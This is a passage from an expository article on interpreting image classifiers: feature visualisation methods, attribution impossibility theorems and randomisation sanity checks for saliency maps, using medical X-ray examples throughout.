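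A deep unit's activation may have many peaks, and the search stops at whichever one it reaches. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. However, their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits or 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs. Large CNNs have units with several quite different peaks, and researchers later proved a limit on what even the highest peak can reveal about a unit's other responses.

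The target to maximise can be a single neuron, a whole channel or a class score. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly maximise whole channels in *Feature Visualization*. A channel applies the same filter at every position, so the picture may repeat one pattern throughout. This repetition comes from the choice of target, and a photograph may need only one copy of the pattern to activate the channel.

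### Why the search produces noise

Without further restrictions, the search usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why, but one cause they identify is that many layers move their filters two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between only once, so the derivatives form a checkerboard even if the filter is smooth. Pooling layers have a similar effect.

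Fine noise is also an efficient way to raise an activation. Suppose a linear unit takes a 224 by 224 image as input, and its weights are a random scatter of 0.01 and −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the activation by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 5, and a person might not notice the change. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, rely on the same sensitivity.

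The noise therefore accurately shows what activates the unit most, but it isn't very informative about how the unit behaves on photographs, because photographs don't contain such patterns. Researchers restrict the search to get a more natural picture, which usually activates the unit less.

### Smoothing, shifting and scaling

A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightness values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total of 1, so the penalty favours the second. But an even row has a total of 0, so the penalty discourages real edges as well as noise. Blurring the image after every step has much the same drawback. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it blurs the image but preserves strong edges.

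Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the image has to activate the unit in many positions. A unit with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 responds to the input 1, −1, 1, −1 with an activation of 4. Shifting the input by one pixel, with the last value moving to the front, gives −4, so the average is 0. If the weights and input are both 1, 1, −1, −1, the activation is 4 before the shift and 0 after it, which averages 2. Broad patterns therefore keep more of their activation under jitter than fine ones. Olah and colleagues also resize the image by up to 5% and rotate it by up to 5 degrees at each of 2,560 steps.

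Olah and colleagues' most important technique is to search over waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad waves that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform converts pixels into these waves. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger, so Olah and colleagues give them a larger scale. If a broad wave has a scale of 10 and a fine wave a scale of 1, plain gradient ascent moves the broad wave 100 times as far for the same derivative, because the scale counts once in the derivative and again when the software converts the waves back to pixels. The scaling doesn't move the peaks, but it may change which peak the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether a pixel search would reach the same peak with enough time, because the pixel search was still improving very slowly after many steps.

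In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) attribute the smoothness of their images to using waves instead of pixels, but the benefit depends on scaling the waves. Without scaling, plain gradient ascent on waves changes the image exactly as it would on pixels, apart from the step size. Their published algorithm has no scaling, so the smoothness must come from its random shifts and rotations, or from something in the software that isn't in the published version.

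These remedies can also hide a pattern the unit uses. In the study by Zech and colleagues, signs of which hospital an X-ray came from were spread across most of the image. If a unit detected the fine grain of one hospital's scanner, a search that suppresses fine detail would tend to remove the pattern an engineer needed to see.

### Borrowing from photographs

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) says neuron visualisation has seen limited adoption because it relies on such tricks and is difficult to apply to deeper networks. Several methods use information from real photographs to try to improve the results.

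Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, limit the search to images produced by a second network, a generator G that turns a list of numbers y into a realistic image. The search changes y to maximise a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Many of the resulting images, such as one of a single table lamp with a shade and a base, look almost like photographs.

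The generator learned from ImageNet photographs, so the realism could come from the generator rather than the unit. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three more networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They made the altered classes by shuffling the quarters of each image for the first network, swapping colour channels for the second and blurring the images for the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for units of the altered classes, but often produced coherent, natural-looking images for units of the ordinary classes. This is strong evidence that the unit affects the layout, colour and sharpness of the picture.

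A picture made with a generator network is weaker evidence about any particular detail of what a unit has learned. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. But the generator may have added the grass because it also learned from photographs of lawn mowers on grass. The quality of the pictures also fell as the network under study became less like the one used to train the generator. The researchers found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit, so they chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures.

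Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, use much less information from photographs. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Their method, MACO, sets all the magnitudes to their averages over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases φ:

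x(φ) = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}), with the magnitudes r fixed

Here F⁻¹ converts the waves back into pixels. Fine waves can't grow stronger than they are in an average photograph, so the search needs no penalty, although MACO still adds random crops and noise. Fel and colleagues chose to fix the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. This is a reason to expect plausible pictures, but not necessarily faithful ones. For example, if a unit responds only to fine stripes, its picture will still contain the broad light and dark areas of an average photograph. MACO can fade out some of these areas by averaging the pixel derivatives over the search and making the parts with small averages transparent.

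Fel and colleagues also measured how much the restrictions reduced activation. On a vision transformer, MACO's pictures reached a class score of about 5. Removing the random crops raised it to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the pictures became less like photographs. The older Fourier method scored 3.2 with its random transformations and 12.4 without them. In both cases, the more natural picture activated the unit less than half as much as the picture made without these restrictions. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture is not automatically a good explanation, and that revealing a spurious cue may require a less natural picture.

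They also report that the older Fourier method fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations it uses. The failure may be less complete than they report, because Zhu and Cangelosi used a similar search on a modern CNN and a vision transformer and obtained recognisable ladybirds and pineapples. However, Zhu and Cangelosi judged their pictures only by eye.

VITAL (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches a synthetic image's activations to those of real reference images instead of searching for a maximum. The reference images are either random photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate an inner unit. VITAL records the activations they cause in a few layers, then adjusts the synthetic image until it causes similar ones. It compares the activations in each channel by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 0 and 3 at three positions in the synthetic image,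 and 4, 1 and 0 in the reference. VITAL pairs 5 with 4, 3 with 1 and 0 with 0, so the average squared difference is (1 + 4 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.67. Because the number of strong responses matters but their positions don't, a picture tiled with dog faces gets a large penalty.

An inner unit that detects birds' beaks may have reference patches full of grass. To keep the grass out of the visualisation, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, which it calculates with layer-wise relevance propagation. This is a saliency method, so the visualisation depends partly on its accuracy.

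ResNet50, a 50-layer CNN, assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures and 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL's pictures are more recognisable partly because they are designed to reproduce the network's response to photographs of the same class. Each picture therefore summarises how the network represents those photographs. Nothing in the method would lead it to show a feature absent from them, even if that feature activated the unit more strongly. Görgün and colleagues object to generators because nobody can tell what comes from the network and what from the generator, but their own choice of reference images raises a milder version of the same problem.

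### Real images that activate a unit

Instead of synthesising an image, researchers can run a large collection of images through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. These images are natural, and no regulariser has shaped them. Researchers can also see what activates the unit moderately or not at all, whereas activation maximisation usually gives one extreme example.

A weakness of using real images is that each contains many things at once. The X-rays that most activate a side-marker unit would show ribs and a heart as well as the letter L, while a neuron visualisation might show only L-shaped strokes. Occlusion, which covers parts of an image in turn, helps to find the part that activates the unit. Nguyen and colleagues compared their synthetic images with real images that Zhou and colleagues had marked using occlusion, and both kinds of image usually led to the same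 description of a unit. Using real images also requires a suitable collection. An outside auditor without access to a hospital's X-rays may never see the only kind of image that activates a particular unit.

A single synthetic image can hide how varied a unit's preferred inputs are. Olah and colleagues give an example from GoogLeNet, a CNN also known as InceptionV1. The ordinary visualisation of one unit shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. They then made several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Real images, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, broadly confirmed this. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, also search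 for a batch of images that differ from one another but all activate the same unit strongly. However, Olah and colleagues found that rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details such as eyes.

Variety can also explain why some visualisations look broken. Nguyen and colleagues found that pictures for "school bus" often showed the bus cut off at the side, and that only 2% of the training photographs showed a whole bus in a typical view. When they moved those photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, pictures for the new class's unit showed whole buses, so the cropped pictures had reflected the training data.

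Later experiments compared how well synthetic and real images help people predict a unit's response. Other tests compare activations layer by layer to check whether both kinds of image activate the unit through the same earlier units.

### Units with several meanings

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. One GoogLeNet unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. If a unit in an X-ray network responded to both side markers and the edges of ribs, a visualisation that showed only the markers would mislead an engineer about what the unit does.

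One explanation is that a layer can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. Suppose a cat's face activates unit 1 by 2 and unit 2 by 1, and a car activates them by 1 and 2. Each unit responds to both, but the combination 2a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the units' activations, is 3 for the cat and 0 for the car. Such a weighted combination is called a direction, and activation maximisation can target it just as it can a single unit.

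Finding the right directions is difficult. Olah and colleagues say they had almost no idea how to choose them. They report that random directions often seemed meaningful, but less often than single units did.

Sparse dictionaries offer a way to choose. A dictionary is a list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, often many more than there are units, from which a few at a time are enough to reconstruct a layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the list by minimising

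‖a − Σᵢ fᵢ·dᵢ‖² + λ·Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where a is the layer's list of activations and fᵢ is the amount of direction i. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the amounts towards zero. With the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), the cat's face above needs 1 of the first and 0 of the second. Researchers now train sparse autoencoders on large vision models such as CLIP, and often interpret a direction by looking at the real images that contain most of it. But two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts can learn partly different dictionaries. A clear picture of a direction is therefore not proof that the network uses that direction.

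Fel and colleagues combined MACO with CRAFT, a related dictionary method that allows no negative values. They visualised the directions CRAFT found in ResNet50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and showed examples beside real image patches that activate the same directions. In 2025, Görgün and colleagues adapted VITAL to directions from CRAFT by starting the relevance calculation from the weights of a direction instead of a single unit.

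### The case for neuron visualisation

Advocates claim that neuron visualisations show how a network builds up its representation of the world. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the article, describes GoogLeNet as detecting edges first, then textures, patterns and finally parts of objects. Zhu and Cangelosi report a similar progression in MobileNet, a small CNN, from edges to honeycombs and grids, and then to patterns resembling fur and eyes. In both cases, people chose the labels by looking at the pictures.

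A gallery of units doesn't show which ones matter for a given decision. Google Research acknowledged this gap in the earlier work when it announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. In that paper, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) try to close the gap with semantic dictionaries. A semantic dictionary pairs each activation that an image causes with a visualisation of the unit, and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. For a photograph of a Labrador, the list includes pictures that look like floppy ears, a dog's snout and fur. The researchers prefer pictures to words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths and degrees of droop.

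"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" estimates each hidden unit's effect on the class score with gradient times input, multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to it. Saturation can distort this estimate, but the researchers consider it sound between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. They also found that attributions from high-level features to the output were more consistent than attributions to pixels. They acknowledge that their interfaces only work if a unit means roughly the same thing in every image, which is not true of polysemantic units. They also acknowledge that they chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, so the interfaces may not work as well on other CNNs.

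In 2020, Olah and other researchers used visualisations to trace circuits in InceptionV1, meaning groups of units and the weights that connect them. One unit that appeared to detect cars had positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its filter and from a wheel detector in the lower part. The visualisations suggested the labels, and the weights provided a separate check, since cars have windows above their wheels. This is better evidence than a picture alone, but it still depends on the window and wheel labels being right.

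Görgün and colleagues drew smaller circuits with VITAL, using the three channels most relevant to a class. For "pineapple", the channels appeared to detect groups of fruit, and many training photographs show pineapples among other fruit. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has learned a peculiarity of its training data. This is reasonable, but VITAL builds its pictures from real patches that activate the channel, and those patches may contain several kinds of fruit simply because the photographs do. A more direct test would be to remove the other fruit from a photograph and see whether the pineapple score falls.

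## What can be proved about the pictures

Several researchers have asked whether a picture alone can show how a network would respond to a changed input, without an experiment such as removing the other fruit from the pineapple photograph. Readers often use an attribution to infer what the network would do if the input changed, or a neuron visualisation to infer how the unit responds to other images. The researchers proved that both inferences require some knowledge of the network as well as the picture.

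### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Suppose a pneumonia score depends only on the brightness x of one patch of an X-ray, where the baseline is 0 and the actual brightness is 1. One network computes f(x) = x, and another computes g(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75 and 1.5 − 2(x − 0.75) after it. Both score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Integrated Gradients is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to this change in score, so it gives the patch an attribution of 1 in both networks. But if the patch darkens from 1 to 0.9, f falls to 0.9 while g rises to 1.2. A doctor therefore can't infer from the attribution alone whether brightening the patch would raise the score.

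An attribution of 0 can mislead in the same way. Let h(x) = 1 − x/3 for x up to 0.75, and h(x) = x above that. This network outputs 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the patch gets an attribution of 0, even though h behaves exactly like f near the input.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem affects every method that is both complete and linear, whether the baseline is one image or many. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Linearity extends the one-patch example to a whole image, because a network could compute f or g on one pixel and ignore the rest, and that pixel would get an attribution of 1 either way. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM are not complete,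 so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Reading a map as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the reader of a map as someone conducting a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score ignores small changes to a side marker, and the alternative that such changes move the score by at least 0.1. The reader sees the attributions and may use any rule to decide, including one that involves tossing a coin. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the networks that fit the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method,

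specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Always rejecting the null hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, and tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 for each. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a total above 1.

The proof rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of interest, as a black baseline usually does. Second, the set of possible networks must include ones that show any behaviour under test near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. The proof takes one network for each hypothesis and adds bends at a distance from the input, like the bend in g at 0.75, until the two networks' attributions match. Because the reader sees the same attributions for both, they reject the null hypothesis with the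 same probability p in each case. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − p, and sensitivity at most p.

People draw the inference the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that the criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The network h shows why a value near zero doesn't establish that.

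In the example, Integrated Gradients correctly gives the change in score between black and the actual brightness. Sarpong and Commey describe failures of this kind as cases where someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed to answer. The gradient is the better guide to the effect of a slight change in brightness, since it is 1 for f and −2 for g.

Bilodeau and colleagues also present a guarantee that the gradient shows whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes. How small they must be depends on the network, and the gradient doesn't show the limit. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop a general criterion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, calling an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the network might be computing. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the network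 could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. Extra knowledge can help with the networks above, since someone who knew that g has no bend between 0.75 and 1 could use the gradient of −2 to predict its score exactly in that range.

### Eight datasets, and a direct alternative

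A worst-case bound doesn't show how attributions perform on ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and sampled 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it and whether the output varied unusually much. They then checked how well the attributions predicted these results.

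SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, and the researchers suggest this is because those networks were simpler. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. This is good evidence against reading a single pixel's value literally, but weaker evidence about heatmaps as doctors use them, because the tests examined ten individual pixels per image and doctors look at whole regions.

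The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and run the network on altered inputs. Suppose the score can't change by more than L for each unit of change in a feature, and the question is whether it ever changes by ε or more within a distance δ. With n random queries, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.05 and L = δ = 1, 22 queries are enough to reach 90% sensitivity. The same limit on L would not solve the problem with complete and linear attributions, because the counterexamples can also satisfy that limit.

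Direct querying takes many runs when many features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example in which reaching a sensitivity above 90% for ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so at the same rate 20 pixels would take about 200 million. These figures are for checking every combination of changes, but an engineer who wants to know what happens when black background replaces the side marker can make that one edit and compare two scores.

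### What a unit's extremes leave open

Activation maximisation can also run in reverse to find the input that activates a unit least. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask how well a reader who knows both extreme inputs and their activations could predict the unit's response to any other image. They assume the search finds the true extremes.

Suppose one unit computes u(x) = x for inputs between 0 and 1, and another stays at 0 until x = 0.95 and then rises linearly to 1. Both are highest at 1, and a search for the lowest response could return 0 for both. But at x = 0.9, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0. In an X-ray network, two such units might both have visualisations full of L-shaped strokes, even though the first responds to anything roughly like an L and the second only to a nearly perfect match.

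A reader who knows only the highest and lowest activations can guess the value halfway between them and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for most kinds of function, also knowing the inputs that produce those two activations doesn't improve this guarantee. In a pair like the one their proof uses, one function stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while the other climbs to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5 the activations are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two.

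They repeat the analysis with different assumptions about what the reader already knows:

| What the reader knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| The network minimises its average error on some data | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
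| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that the reader's prediction is not guaranteed to be accurate. For nearly every unit of that kind, there is another unit with the same extremes whose response differs badly from the reader's prediction. A prediction for a particular unit may still be correct.

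The row about slopes shows how knowledge of the network can help. If the extremes are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and the slope can't exceed 1, the unit's activation must equal x. If the limit is 2, the pair of functions in the proof is possible again and the halfway guess is the best available at x = 0.5, but the activation at x = 0.9 must still be at least 0.8. The theorem is about a prediction's worst error over all inputs, which this local knowledge doesn't reduce. It may not help much in practice either, because photographs usually look very different from a neuron visualisation.

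The "no" for linear units with several inputs is more surprising, and arises because each pixel has a fixed range. Over inputs between 0 and 1, the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) they give 1 and 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could remove this ambiguity. Among inputs of length 1, the linear unit with weights (3, 4) had its highest activation, 5, at (0.6, 0.8). Anyone who knew that the unit was linear, with no constant, could recover the weights exactly by multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 5.

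The theorem still applies when real photographs replace the synthetic picture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can have the same five or ten most activating images and still behave differently on other inputs, even ones quite close to those images.

### Maps that partly redraw the input

Proofs explain why some methods that change the rules of the backward pass produce maps that look convincing but hardly depend on the class. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a CNN with one convolutional layer and random weights. As the number of filters grows, guided backpropagation on this network approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class is being explained.

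An example with a two-pixel patch, (1, 0), and eight filters shows why. Each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) appears twice, once with a weight of 1 in the class score and once with a weight of −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch. Guided backpropagation adds the active copies that have a positive weight and gets (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. For another class, the positive weights might belong to the other copies, but the sum would be the same. In the plain gradient, the copies with positive and negative weights cancel, though with random weights they would leave noise.

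Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to recover the image with an error below 0.1. Small filters make the recovery easier, so local connections matter as well as the backward ReLU. A deconvnet on this simple network produces noise, but adding max-pooling makes it behave much like guided backpropagation. Adding more layers with random weights barely changes these results.

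The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't apply directly to a trained network. Trained filters respond to only some kinds of patch, which leaves gaps in the recovered image. This fits what Nie and colleagues saw in a trained VGG-16, where guided backpropagation removed some of the background from a photograph of a cat but gave almost the same picture for other classes.

The relevance rules can fail for a different reason. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) analyse the z⁺-rule, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses only positive contributions. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance values by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers, which decide the class, therefore have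 less and less influence on the picture.

Suppose every layer passes two thirds of a neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to that neuron's neighbour. An explanation for "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0) and one for "dog" starts with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five layers they are about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two maps look alike. If the weights were instead 2 and −1, the explanations would be (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two layers. Negative weights can therefore keep the classes apart, though here they also make the values grow. Sixt and colleagues found that giving negative contributions enough weight prevented the convergence but made the maps rather noisy.

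The researchers tested three networks on 200 images each. Of the methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT avoided convergence, which they traced to its mixing of positive and negative relevance. When they removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which strongly supports their explanation. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation also avoids convergence when it reduces to gradient times input. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers and can be partly local, so a map may still differ between places in the image after it has stopped differing between classes.

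*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that these theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that the maps represent the input information used in the decision and should not be read as scores for the inputs. It also notes that people have used such maps to detect spurious cues. If this reading is right, the maps may be useful for finding patterns the network picks up. But a doctor would still be wrong to read the bright areas as evidence for pneumonia in particular, because the map for another finding could look nearly the same.

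### Correlated features

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so two networks can reach similar accuracy while relying on different pixels. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Stable" means that the same ranking applies to every retrained network, and "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that attributions add up to the score.

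The central proof takes only a few lines: if one network relies more on the left of two pixels and another relies more on the right, no single ranking can match both. This is correct but follows almost directly from the definitions. A ranking that changes when the network changes may simply reflect a real difference between the networks.

Caraker and colleagues used the Lean proof assistant to check that their conclusions follow from their assumptions, but this can't confirm that the assumptions hold for CNNs. Their more general argument, that training will inevitably produce networks with opposite rankings, requires that swapping two correlated inputs always yields another model of the same kind. A CNN slides the same filters over the whole image, so it can't generally compensate for a swap of two pixels. The detailed bounds mainly concern boosted decision trees, and those for neural networks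 are conditional.

The preprint also misreports Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when Integrated Gradients has both. Its practical advice, which doesn't depend on these points, is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features that the average can't separate. The averaged attributions describe what models trained in this way tend to rely on, but may not describe the particular network a hospital has installed.

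### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The obvious objection to the theorems on attributions and extremes is that they cover too many networks. Training on X-rays might produce functions like f far more often than functions like g. The table's row about networks that minimise their average error doesn't resolve this objection, because its proof uses a dataset constructed to make the misleading function the best fit, and chest X-rays may not resemble that dataset.

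Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so training could easily produce them. They concede that nobody knows how often it does, and that finding out would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data. They also discuss experiments in which people used neuron visualisations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit. This is consistent with the theorem, because people's guesses may work for the units that training usually produces. But nobody can reliably tell in advance whether such guesses will fail for a given unit.

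Bilodeau and colleagues attempt an average-case proof for the functions S(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, a complete attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these functions. Their condition on the baseline is not quite enough to guarantee this, because the baseline's average value also matters. For n = 2, a baseline distribution with an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6 gives opposite signs for about 30% of the functions. A single baseline of 0.8 also meets the condition, but gives opposite signs for only about 2%. Their experiments on trained networks therefore answer the objection better than this proof does, at least for questions about single pixels.

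There is also slight evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues ran activation maximisation on 84 units of InceptionV1, starting from real photographs. The gradient tended to turn less at the start of the search in units that people found easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, based on how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary and suggest testing the idea by training networks to be more linear.

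How much the worst case matters depends partly on who supplies the network. An engineer who trained it on familiar data may reasonably expect typical behaviour and can check with further queries, but a regulator examining a company's network can't rule out that someone designed it to mislead. Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations they could choose almost at will, and they advise against relying on neuron visualisations for such audits. For other purposes, they recommend forming hypotheses about a unit from the pictures and testing them with other methods.

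## Tests that randomise the network or compare its activations

Another way to check a saliency method is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones and see whether the maps change. Randomising all the weights of a network trained to detect pneumonia erases what it learned. If the map for an X-ray stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned in training.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea and concluded that some widely used methods produce much the same map regardless of what the network has learned. Other researchers have since disputed how much the tests prove.

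### Random weights and random labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the network's top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and made the saliency map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. On Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. They also randomised a single layer while leaving the others intact, with similar results.

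For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network of the same design until its answers match more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random would not explain anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

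They compared maps by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels by attribution in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it both with and without the signs of the attributions. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation's maps looked different after the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still gave positive values to most of each handwritten digit. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than the summary suggests, because its SSIM similarity scores on Inception v3 stayed high, close to those of guided backpropagation.

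Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation without signs also showed this resemblance. With signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, the signed results for these two methods and the plain gradient coincided, so the three methods differed only in the results without signs.

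### How a random network can still draw the bird

Both methods with mixed results multiply a gradient by the brightness of the pixel, or by its difference from a baseline. Suppose a strip of an image has two black pixels, with brightness 0, followed by four white ones, with brightness 1. In the trained network the gradient at the white pixels is 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. After randomisation it is 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3. Gradient times input gives

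trained: 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3

random: 0, 0, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3

The black pixels get 0 in both maps, whatever their gradients. The two maps have a rank correlation of 0 when signs are kept, but they are identical when signs are ignored, which gives a correlation of 1. A viewer of the unsigned maps sees the white shape in both and may mistake it for the network's reasoning, although the shape comes from the image.

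*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this account, as it found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps do respond to random weights when computed without the multiplication.

The multiplication can't explain guided backpropagation's failure, because that method doesn't use it. The failure does follow from the theory of why guided backpropagation partly redraws its input. Adebayo and colleagues also compare the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a network. This output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were also the methods least sensitive to randomisation.

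They trace part of this resemblance to convolution itself. Take a row of six pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and a filter with arbitrary weights of −2 and 1. Sliding the filter along the row gives −1, −1, 1, −3, −3. ReLU keeps only the third value, and the score is the sum of what is left. The gradient of this score is

0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0

The gradient is zero everywhere except at the two pixels on either side of the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. Every position in an even area has the same pattern of active and inactive neurons, and therefore the same gradient, but the pattern changes along an edge.

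A saliency map's resemblance to an edge map is therefore weak evidence against the method that produced it. A trained network may well rely on edges, and even the plain gradient, which passes the tests, can trace them. The resemblance is better evidence that people can't judge a method by looking at its maps. A doctor who sees the highlighted outline of a lung beside the word "pneumonia" can't tell by looking whether a trained network, one with random weights or a simple edge filter produced it.

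### Does the verdict depend on the task?

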